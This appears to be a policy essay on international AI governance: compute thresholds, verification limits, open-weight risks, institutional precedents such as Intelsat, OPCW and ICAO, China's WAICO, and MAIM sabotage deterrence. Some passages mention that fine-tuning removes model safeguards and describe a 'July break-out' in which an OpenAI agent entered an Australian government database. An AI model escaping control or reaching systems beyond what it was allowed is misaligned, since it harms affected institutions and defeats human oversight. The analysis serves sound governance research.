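The 90-day training run shows how quickly this could happen. A developer now needs about 1,600 H100s to reach the performance that takes 10²⁵ operations today. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level falls about tenfold every two years. Epoch AI has measured faster declines in the price of running models, ranging from ninefold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, according to Gomes. The table applies the tenfold decline every two years and the ninefold decline every year.

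| Years from now | H100s needed if the requirement falls tenfold every two years | H100s needed if it falls ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 510 | 180 |
| 2 | 160 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 |

The ninefold column probably overstates how fast the computation needed for training falls. The price of running a model also drops when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, and neither reduces the number of operations that training takes. But even in the slower column, the run needs only 160 chips after two years. Well before then, it would have become too small for the system that Baker and colleagues designed, which covers runs that use thousands of chips.

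*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that regulators lower the compute threshold whenever a new model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The European Commission can already revise the EU's threshold without Parliament passing a new law.

This keeps the rule up to date but makes it harder to enforce. With a million registered chips, inspectors looking for 160 missing ones would have to check about 14,400, ten times as many as before. They would also have to watch far more places, because 160 chips fit in an ordinary server room. If the number of chips needed for a run fell by a factor of 3.2 a year while world capacity grew 3.3-fold, the number of such runs the world could carry out at once would grow about tenfold each year.

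A compute threshold works better for slowing the most advanced developers than for keeping a particular ability out of reach permanently. These developers also benefit from more efficient methods, but they have built ever larger sites as well. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. As long as the lead depends on such sites, inspectors can see who might be pulling ahead. But many people may be able to produce in a few years an ability that only the largest sites can produce today, so a compute limit only delays the danger.

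### Why nobody can recall open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, because each downloaded copy works without any further contact with the developer.

Owners can also change their copies. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that training a model on a few dozen examples can remove its safeguards in minutes. The platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them modified versions of earlier ones. Compressed versions of some models run on home computers, where data-centre inspectors would not see them.

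Any check on open weights therefore has to come before release. An agreement could require independent tests, and inspectors could try to confirm that a developer had carried them out. After release, inspectors could still look for people running a model on a very large scale, since thousands of copies working at once need thousands of chips. That would help against large numbers of agents but not against one person who wants advice on making a poison.

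Gomes argues that simply restricting open models may make matters worse by pushing users towards smuggled chips and providers outside any oversight. He prefers to allow wide access while building checks into the hardware that runs the models. This approach would give poorer countries a reason to take part, but billions of existing devices have no such checks, and it could not bring a dangerous model back under control once it was running on them.

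### What inspectors could establish

| Question | Could inspectors answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is there a very large data centre here, and roughly how large is it? | Now, if it is not well hidden |
| Are the registered chips at the declared site? | Now, if owners register them and admit inspectors |
| Is a known site training a model that it has not declared? | Only with new technology |
| Is the model in use the same one that testers approved? | Only with new technology, if the developer wants to keep the model secret |
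| Does anyone have a secret copy of the weights? | No known method could rule it out |
| Has a developer found a much more efficient algorithm? | No known method could rule it out |
| Will the model behave safely in every future situation? | No known method could establish it |

Some checks are already possible without an agreement. Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. A public database of news, company announcements, research and chip shipments was among the most feasible, because independent researchers could start it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports by AI companies came next. Full inventories of data-centre hardware were the least feasible of the three, because an authority would have to compel companies to provide them.

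Ranking the tools by how much they would prove would nearly reverse that order. A database contains only what somebody has published or leaked, and a company can leave its worst news out of a voluntary report. An AI database would be much more useful if inspectors could later compare it with official declarations, as the IAEA does with its own database.

The questions that no known method can settle are about information or future behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent that can reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

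Whether a limit can be verified therefore depends partly on how negotiators word it. Inspectors may eventually be able to enforce a ban on training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, at least for a few years at a time. A ban on dangerous models would leave them arguing about what counts as dangerous, which no measurement could settle. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a developer stayed under a compute limit does not show that the limit was low enough to prevent the harm.

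## What other cross-border institutions offer

Inspection can show whether states are keeping an agreement, but it gives them no reason to join one. International bodies outside the nuclear field have given states reasons to join, such as a share in an expensive machine or landing rights at foreign airports. Only some of the conditions that made these bodies work also hold for AI.

### Joint projects: CERN and Intelsat

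European governments founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for most of them to build alone. Belfield explains that progress in physics had come to depend on larger machines, which first universities and then small countries could no longer afford. The members pooled their money, built the accelerators in one place and let their scientists share them. A country that stops paying loses its part in the research.

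Like giant particle accelerators, the largest AI data centres are enormously expensive, but companies pay for them because they expect to earn the money back. Nobody would have built an accelerator like CERN's for profit. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Publishing results is harmless in particle physics but could be dangerous with a frontier model.

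Bostrom has the same doubts about a "CERN for AGI" as about other joint projects, though he grants that it could be fairer than an American national project and more acceptable to other great powers. Belfield prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with its allies. The allies joined in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology and earlier delivery. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. CERN seems a better model for a joint laboratory that does only safety research, since such a laboratory could publish more of its work.

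Intelsat is a closer match for a project meant to make money. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set it up in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of profits and free access to technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology.

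Votes depended on how much each country used the system. Early estimates of use, based on international telephone traffic, gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. To protect the other countries, fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over the budget, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, so a united Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Nobody could outvote the United States, because a cap on newcomers' votes kept its share above half.

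William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue for copying this arrangement in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They point out that it came together quickly. Congress passed the necessary law in 1962, the founders signed two years later, and the satellites covered the globe by 1969. The United States negotiated with only a few allies, kept the UN out, and left the hardest questions for a second agreement. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, made wider membership possible, capped the American vote at 40%, and began to move management away from COMSAT. The United States had agreed to give up some control later because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. It wanted a design that would also reach poor countries, while AT&T was planning one that would mostly connect rich ones.

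Their paper came out a few months before Bostrom's, so it could answer his objections only by anticipating them. Bostrom points out that Intelsat did not prevent competitors, since the Soviet Union created a rival network and several countries launched their own satellites. He also expects AI companies to prefer running their own projects to doing contract work for an international one. He concedes that foreign governments might find an official partnership more dignified than shares in an American company, and might pay less American tax on the profits.

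MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the competing Soviet network started only in 1971 and stayed tiny, while Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for over a decade. This is true, but it is weak evidence about competition in AI. The Soviet Union was behind in satellite technology and had little use for an international system, because most of its long-distance calls were domestic. China is close behind the United States in AI and has strong reasons to want its own systems.

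They are more convincing on the allies' bargaining power. The United States could have built the satellites without its allies, but it cannot currently make advanced AI chips without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so it has more reason to share control. This dependence could also make the negotiations longer. They claim only that Intelsat is a promising design for a joint AGI project, not that such a project is desirable. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which borrows heavily from Intelsat. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Intelsat's history gives the least support for the monopoly.

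### Certifying states and restricting trade

In aviation, shipping and banking, an international body checks whether each state regulates its own industry properly, and other states restrict business with those that fail. This method needs no joint project. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works and proposes using it for AI.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's system for overseeing airlines and publishes the results. It cannot punish anyone, but the American regulator can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to pass. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states similarly. Foreign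 ports may detain or turn away the ships of a state that fails, and other countries' ships risk inspections and delays if they use its ports.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, checks whether a country has the right laws and then uses a list of eleven outcomes to judge whether they work. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. FATF has only about 40 members, but some 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Most of them had no direct vote on the rules they follow, so FATF is much less multilateral than the two UN agencies.

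Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states in this way. States would first agree on minimum safety standards, and each government would license and inspect its own companies. The organisation would check that each government had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and might also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

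To keep its own certificate, a state might have to write these trade restrictions into its law. This is clever because international punishments usually fail when each government waits for the others to act. The restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to coordinate to avoid applying them.

The design also protects secrets better than an IAEA for AI would, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter the companies' laboratories. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

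AI is harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane, though. A pump designed with an uncertified model looks like any other pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to adapt. People can also download an open-weight model from anywhere, with no seller for a government to punish.

The threat also works best against countries that depend on the market but are not important to it. A small state needs to keep its flights to America, but if the United States or China failed an AI audit, few governments would cut themselves off from its models. The proposal also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that arms control is slow and that companies are likely to create the serious risks first. That was reasonable in 2023, but a government could escape the rules by moving its most dangerous project into the defence ministry.

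Aviation regulators also learn from accidents. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai. A similar AI regime could improve after limited failures such as July's break-out, but it would offer much less protection if the first serious failure were irreversible.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

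The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which Üzümcü used to run, is one precedent for the kind of global control that he and Robinson want for AI. Its inspectors have visited private factories since the late 1990s.

The OPCW, which has 193 member states, enforces a treaty that bans toxic chemicals made or kept as weapons but allows the same chemicals for peaceful purposes, in amounts that fit those purposes. Inspectors can't observe purpose directly, so the treaty also lists particular chemicals in three groups, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Companies report to their governments, which declare the plants that handle more than a set amount. Inspectors visit some of these plants to check the declarations. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with states that have not joined, so those states lose some trade by staying out.

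This partly answers the objection that AI has no clear line between peaceful and military use. Negotiators could ban a purpose, such as designing biological weapons, and let inspectors check something measurable, such as large training runs. But quantities matter with chemicals because an army needs tonnes of them and uses them up, and neither is true of model weights.

Whether companies support inspections also matters. Chemical manufacturers took part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention and came to support it. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. That convention still has no inspectors. AI companies have at least as much to hide from competitors, so an inspectorate would probably need their help to design its procedures.

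The OPCW has done better with declared weapons than with hidden ones. By 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared chemicals, but the agency's investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

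### Expert panels on climate and AI

A body that only gives scientific advice requires much less of states. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has scientists assess published studies and does no research of its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The process is also slow, with main assessments usually coming out at least five years apart. An AI panel working at that pace would describe systems that were no longer in use.

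The UN's scientific panel on AI is meant to be quicker. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year. They can also investigate individual events, and the panel published its account of the July break-out within months. Climate science rarely calls for such investigations, but they may be the most useful thing an AI panel can do, because governments need to know what went wrong before they can agree on a rule.

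The IPCC can rely mostly on data that climate scientists publish, but much of the evidence the panel needs about frontier AI is inside a few companies. Outside investigators could reconstruct the July attack because they had transcripts of what the agents did. If a company refused to share such records, the panel could do little about it.

The panel's work feeds into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, academics and civil society groups first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). At the opening, Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI and warned that chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, as Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose such controls. When a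 UN advisory body proposed the panel and other modest steps in 2024, Bostrom took the proposals as a sign that international plans were far from being able to govern AGI.

The history of climate policy supports him. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and global emissions have risen in most years since. Governments that accept the same facts may still disagree about who should pay. But a treaty on superintelligence would need a shared belief in the danger, and a trusted panel is one of the few ways to build it.

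### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield combines several of these methods in a package that depends on control of advanced chips:

1. **National rules.** Companies would have to notify their government before a very large training run, and later to submit a risk assessment. Governments would also set security standards, audit data centres and eventually decide whether a company could release a risky model.
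2. **An International AI Agency.** It would bring these national rules into line with each other, check compliance and help states share the benefits of AI. It would start with joint testing and remote monitoring and try inspections only later.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Its members would not export large numbers of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.
4. **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would together build the largest data centres and train frontier models.

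The agency differs from the one Trager and colleagues propose because it would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments. Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

Chips give every state that wants frontier AI a reason to take part, and a state could not evade the rules for long by stockpiling chips, since new ones soon outclass old ones. The export agreement would need the active support of only five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But the scheme also gives China a strong reason to develop its own competitive chips.

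China, the package's main difficulty, also poses other problems. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, calls a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last stage. The allies would therefore cooperate with each other while coercing their main rival. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chip exports to China, and that the agreement would at least offer a way to get those restrictions loosened. That would be an improvement for China, but China would have to let a group of its rivals judge whether it had complied.

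Belfield also ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one. The allied project comes first on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. The ranking compares only Western projects, so it is weak evidence of how peaceful an allied project would look to the Chinese government.

The national rules have also weakened since Belfield wrote the paper in 2024. The paper relied partly on an American executive order that made companies report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

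### One agency or several

A single agency could do most of this work, or states could divide it among several bodies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws lessons for this choice from the history of other institutions.

A central agency would avoid the gaps and duplicated work of a regime complex, and it could offer states access to models in exchange for inspections, much as the IAEA pairs technical help with inspection. But a dispute over inspections could then delay its other work, including uncontroversial scientific advice. The tasks also call for different kinds of organisation. A scientific panel needs members from many countries for people to trust it, while inspectors who see commercial secrets should be few and carefully vetted. Trager and colleagues note that private bodies can act faster than intergovernmental ones but face more doubts about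 their legitimacy. ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system, is effective, but states often complain that they have too little influence over it.

In aviation, ICAO sets minimum standards and audits states, while national regulators, regional bodies, airports and airlines do most of the work of keeping passengers safe. This regime complex functions well, largely because its members use the same standards and face consequences for failing to meet them.

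For AI, the best arrangement is probably to tie standards, audits and access to chips closely together, and keep scientific advice separate from them. If a scientific panel's findings could trigger sanctions, governments would put pressure on its scientists. But states would have little reason to care about the result of an audit that had no effect on trade or access to chips.

| Institution | Function | Source of compliance | Main weakness for AI |
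|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Shared research and facilities | Access to machines that members could not afford alone | Companies already pay for AI, and open results could be dangerous |
| Intelsat | Joint ownership of a commercial system | Profits, service and votes | A strong rival can build its own system |
| ICAO and IMO | Standards and audits of states | Access to foreign airports and ports | Products made with banned AI are hard to recognise |
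| FATF | Audits of financial controls | Fear of being blacklisted | Powerful states are hard to blacklist |
| OPCW | Declarations and inspections in industry | Treaty duties and trade restrictions | Inspectors cannot count copies of a model |
| IPCC | Expert consensus | None; it only advises | Slow, and much of the evidence on AI is secret |

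## Who should belong, and the case against cooperating at all

The chemical weapons agency admits nearly every state, while the Financial Action Task Force has few members but most of the world has promised to follow its rules. The founders of an AI body could copy either model. They could also make a deal only with their main rival, or decide that holding the rival back is safer than bargaining with it.

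### Arguments for and against admitting every state

The moral argument for universal membership is that everyone bears the risk. Australia had no part in building OpenAI's agents, yet one of them got into an Australian government database. That gives Australia a claim to protection and a hearing. Its claim to a vote on how OpenAI tests its systems is less obvious, since other arrangements could also protect Australians.

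There is also the practical argument that companies could put data centres in states outside the agreement, much as shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules. This argument is fairly weak for now, because a host country needs advanced chips and the few states that produce them can refuse to sell. It will get stronger as more countries learn to make chips and dangerous training runs need fewer of them.

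Legitimacy also matters for practical reasons, since each government would have to enforce most of the rules at home and would have less reason to enforce those it had no part in writing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who warn that a "club" of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, which is also a common complaint about the NPT. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), explains that states have usually sought consensus in disarmament talks even where the formal rules did not require it. Many states think only a text everyone accepts will be credible and workable on a matter as sensitive as security.

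However, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, points out that the UN almost always treats consensus as unanimity, so one state can hold up the rest, and negotiators water texts down or postpone decisions. If each of 193 states independently had only a 1% chance of blocking a text, the chance that none of them blocked it would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. Real states influence each other and can trade favours, so the true odds may be better, but those trades often weaken the text.

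A weak treaty can attract almost every state without restraining any of them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and ran an enormous secret weapons programme anyway.

Leaks are easier to manage than vetoes. Bostrom worried about staff from nearly 200 countries working near model weights, but a body can have many members and let very few people see its secrets. The IAEA already keeps much of what its inspectors learn about a country confidential, even from other member states. This works for an inspectorate but would be harder in a joint project to build AI, where members would expect a share of the technology.

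### China's open-membership organisation

China is setting up a body that any state may join, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Iran, Vietnam and others signed on 31 July, as the ministry recorded in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The UN Secretary-General attended the Shanghai ceremony, but WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global reported in *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

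China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it, that WAICO had 38 founding members, and that China was still working to get the organization running, Xinhua reported.

A council will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists WAICO's priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: training people and spreading AI in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and supporting the UN's work. They do not include inspecting frontier developers or limiting what they build. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly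 half of the world's population and territory. None of the five chip producers that Belfield's export agreement would need is among those members, and China is the only member with a leading AI developer.

Critics suspect that WAICO will be a Chinese project despite its multilateral form. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO can matter without replacing existing institutions, because training officials and setting standards can gradually change what governments regard as good practice, including on state control of information. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, is less sure that it will make rules. She sees it mostly as a way to group together what China already does with individual countries, and says little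 is known about how it will work or who will pay for it.

Blablová's reading fits the evidence better so far. WAICO recruited members quickly because it offers poorer states AI and asks little of them, so its membership is weak evidence that the same states would accept inspection.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) credits much of China's appeal to cheap models that anyone can download. This openness may conflict with safety, because nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with several companies whether to keep letting foreigners download their models' weights, and Chatham House expects that restrictions would make Chinese models less popular.

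### A coalition that grows

The opposite approach is to start with the states that have the most leverage. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI as Eisenhower used America's nuclear lead in "Atoms for Peace". Participants would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI broadly, and together keep essential inputs such as chips from states that stay out. Both the benefits and access to chips would give outsiders a reason to join.

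There is some evidence that such a coalition could grow. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January. Joining a framework is much easier than opening a data centre to inspectors. It is also easier for a state that wants American technology than for one that is trying to replace it, so the example is weak evidence about what China would do.

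An agreement between the United States and China alone would start with the two states that matter most to the AI race. Their rivalry need not rule it out. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements while competing for nuclear dominance and reactor customers.

| | UN-wide body | Coalition that later admits others | US-China agreement |
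|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, and one state can block a consensus | Fast among allies, slow with rivals | Fast if both governments want it; otherwise nothing happens |
| Coverage | Could reach every state that hosts AI | Most of the chip supply chain, but not China at first | Nearly all frontier developers today, fewer as the technology spreads |
| Legitimacy | The strongest claim of the three | Good among members; outsiders may see a cartel | Weak elsewhere, because two states decide for everyone |
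| Security | Poor if every member sees secrets, better with a small inspectorate | Good, since many allies already share intelligence | Each side has to reveal something to its main rival |
| Enforcement | Weak against permanent members of the Security Council | Strong while members control the chips | Each side can resume racing if the other cheats, but nobody else can compel them |

The coalition does well on most of these criteria, but it leaves out the rival whose behaviour matters most. If the main danger is a race between American and Chinese developers, a coalition without China can slow its own side or try to slow China, but neither is an agreement to stop racing. A UN-wide body would include both countries, but only on terms both would accept, so it would still need a deal between them.

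Governments could also combine the designs. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, having first agreed on terms between themselves, presented identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states then pressed for changes, including a stronger promise of disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. The treaty favored the superpowers, and an AI agreement made this way would probably favor the states that drafted it.

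### The case for keeping a lead

All three designs assume that cooperating is better than winning, which many people in Washington doubt. In a survey of the American debate over chip exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a group that favours "control" and thinks letting transformative AI spread beyond a handful of close allies is too dangerous to justify the extra chip sales. This view is particularly influential among national security officials.

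The strongest case against cooperating starts from Bostrom's own premise that the first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. If so, it matters a great deal whether that developer answers to voters and courts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Chatham House says that "human control" of AI, which China advocates, effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. And since inspectors cannot yet check what a data centre is training, a democracy that kept its promise to slow down could lose, perhaps permanently, to a dictatorship that broke the same promise.

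A lead can also give a developer time to work on safety, as in the 2013 race model. Someone who distrusts the American government could accept this part of the argument, because it requires only that some developer be far enough ahead to pause.

But the lead in AI is small. In August 2026 Chatham House reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model anyone can download, ranked third on one index of AI performance, behind two of Anthropic's models. A leader that is only months ahead has little time for caution, and the fear of its rival that made it want the lead also gives it a reason not to use that time for caution.

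Assuming that a democracy would stay one is also risky. Presidents need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and they can refuse. A government with superintelligence might need far fewer of them. And building a system in a democracy doesn't help anyone if its makers lose control of it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals may not wait to find out how a leader would behave. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that they have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not it can control the result. If the state keeps control, it can threaten its rivals, and if it loses control, it endangers everyone.

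This is the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the version of nuclear deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Rivals could quietly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want states to tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular steps, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

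In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They expect sabotage to be feasible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

The parallel with mutual assured destruction is loose. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer the common objection that a state may not know who sabotaged its data centre. They say it does not need to know, because the prospect of losing the project should be enough to deter it.

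By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the attempt takes resources worth 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The average result is a net gain of 5, so the state should try. If each successful act of sabotage also did 10 points of other damage, the average result would be −4 and the state should hold back. Deterrence therefore needs either nearly certain sabotage or some further punishment, and further punishment makes a wider war more likely.

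Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop the project. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods. This is reasonable, but a weaker claim than "mutual assured" suggests.

Timing is another worry. David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has seen one, so a cautious government might attack early in case Abecassis is right, perhaps on poor intelligence. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, which makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without a doctrine.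 The fear would exist without MAIM, but governments may resort to sabotage sooner if they come to regard it as normal.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison weakens their case, because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 attacks. A state whose data centres were attacked would likewise have good reason to spread its chips among smaller, hidden sites.

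Even this case against cooperation allows for a good deal of it. Hendrycks and colleagues want all states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to verification, since states are unlikely to accept inspectors without a strong reason. MAIM might get rivals to negotiate, but as a permanent arrangement it would require every nuclear power to keep judging the others' research correctly.

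### Deterrence under a multinational body

A 2026 proposal would combine MAIM with joint development. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few secure sites and develop AI there. It could cut off anyone who misused the compute or models it controlled. Member states would keep ways to stop the organisation itself, ranging from off-switches that several of them operated together to, in an extreme case, action by a single state.

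Concentrating compute would make checking easier because any large undeclared site would itself be a violation, as it would have been in 1946 under international ownership of uranium mines. The proposal would also have the organisation monitor how members use their systems, because two states with equally good AI could still race to automate their armies and factories, a problem that MAIM leaves open.

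Its weak point is getting started, because the leading states would have to hand over what puts them ahead, as the United States would have had to in 1946. To address this, the proposal would have countries such as France and Britain form an open coalition early and announce, in deliberately vague terms, when they might intervene against a project outside it. It is hard to believe that the United States or China would give up its data centres over such a threat from France, though either might seriously consider an offer to share costs and reduce the risk of war.

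### When the body itself is the danger

An organisation that controlled most frontier compute could become more powerful than any government. If a faction captured it, outside rivals might be too weak to resist. Immanuel Kant, who favoured a federation of free states, feared in 1795 that a single world power would become a soulless despotism. He expected it to decay into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. AI that could watch everyone and enforce orders everywhere might remove that limit on a world government's power.

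The objection applies mainly to a body that builds AI or controls access to it. A scientific panel has no power it could use to rule, and an inspectorate that only reports its findings has very little. The objection applies just as much to a single country or company that wins the race, so it is a poor reason to prefer a national monopoly to an international one.

Dividing the body's powers is the most obvious protection. One organisation could run the data centres, another could inspect them, a court could settle disputes, and several states could hold keys like the ones Bostrom suggested. If a few of those states could halt the project, it would be harder to abuse but easier to blackmail. Separate organisations would offer little protection if the same two governments chose all their leaders.

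With an expiry date, the body would have to seek consent again to continue. The European Coal and Steel Community, which put its members' coal and steel under a common authority in 1952, ended on schedule after fifty years. The NPT had a 25-year term, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up a chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. An AI body would need a much shorter term, perhaps a few years. But as the date approached, members might hoard chips in case renewal failed.

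A right to leave protects a state only if it keeps some computing power when it leaves. If the body controlled all the advanced chips, a country that quit would be powerless. Spreading the data centres among members would help, since each could keep those on its own territory, but a state could then leave and take the technology with it, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

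Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations, could give a voice to people whose governments do not represent them. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. There is less precedent at the global level. An assembly of 100 people drawn by lottery discussed climate change before the 2021 summit in Glasgow, but no government had to follow its advice. An AI assembly would have more influence if the body needed its approval to renew the body's mandate. Its members would still depend on experts, and perhaps on AI systems, to understand what they were approving.

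All of these protections rely on people being able to refuse an order, withhold a key or walk out. They would have to be working before the body had AI that could operate without those people.

### Which arguments call for which members

The danger of a race is a reason for the leading powers to make a deal with each other, and including more countries would mostly add vetoes. The argument that democracies should stay ahead in AI supports cooperation among allies at most. But people who want that lead mainly to gain time for safety should prefer a reliable agreement with China, if one were available.

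The risk of sabotage suggests a different list of members. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might prefer war to letting a rival build superintelligence. Russia might object just as much if the United States and China built it together. A stable agreement would therefore have to reassure every state that could attack a data centre, which is more than two states but far fewer than the UN's 193 members.

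The arguments for wide membership are shared risk, legitimacy and the danger of concentrated power. They justify giving most states a say in the rules, in how the benefits are shared and in whether the body continues, but they do not require letting every member see model weights or veto an urgent inspection. The argument about hosting implies that nearly every state will eventually have to accept the rules, though how soon depends on how long a few countries control the supply of advanced chips.

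## Why states and companies have not coordinated

Under any of these designs, each member would have to hold back its AI developers without being sure its rivals were doing the same. The difficulty depends on what a member could gain by racing while the others held back. Game theorists have two simple models of this problem, and an international body would have to do different things in each.

### How much trust restraint requires

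In this example, two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The tables give one state's illustrative score for each outcome, where higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by racing while its rival holds back:

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A state scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

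The other game, the stag hunt, is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. When two states play this game, each does best if both hold back. Katzke and Futerman see a "trust dilemma" of this kind in the race to superintelligence.

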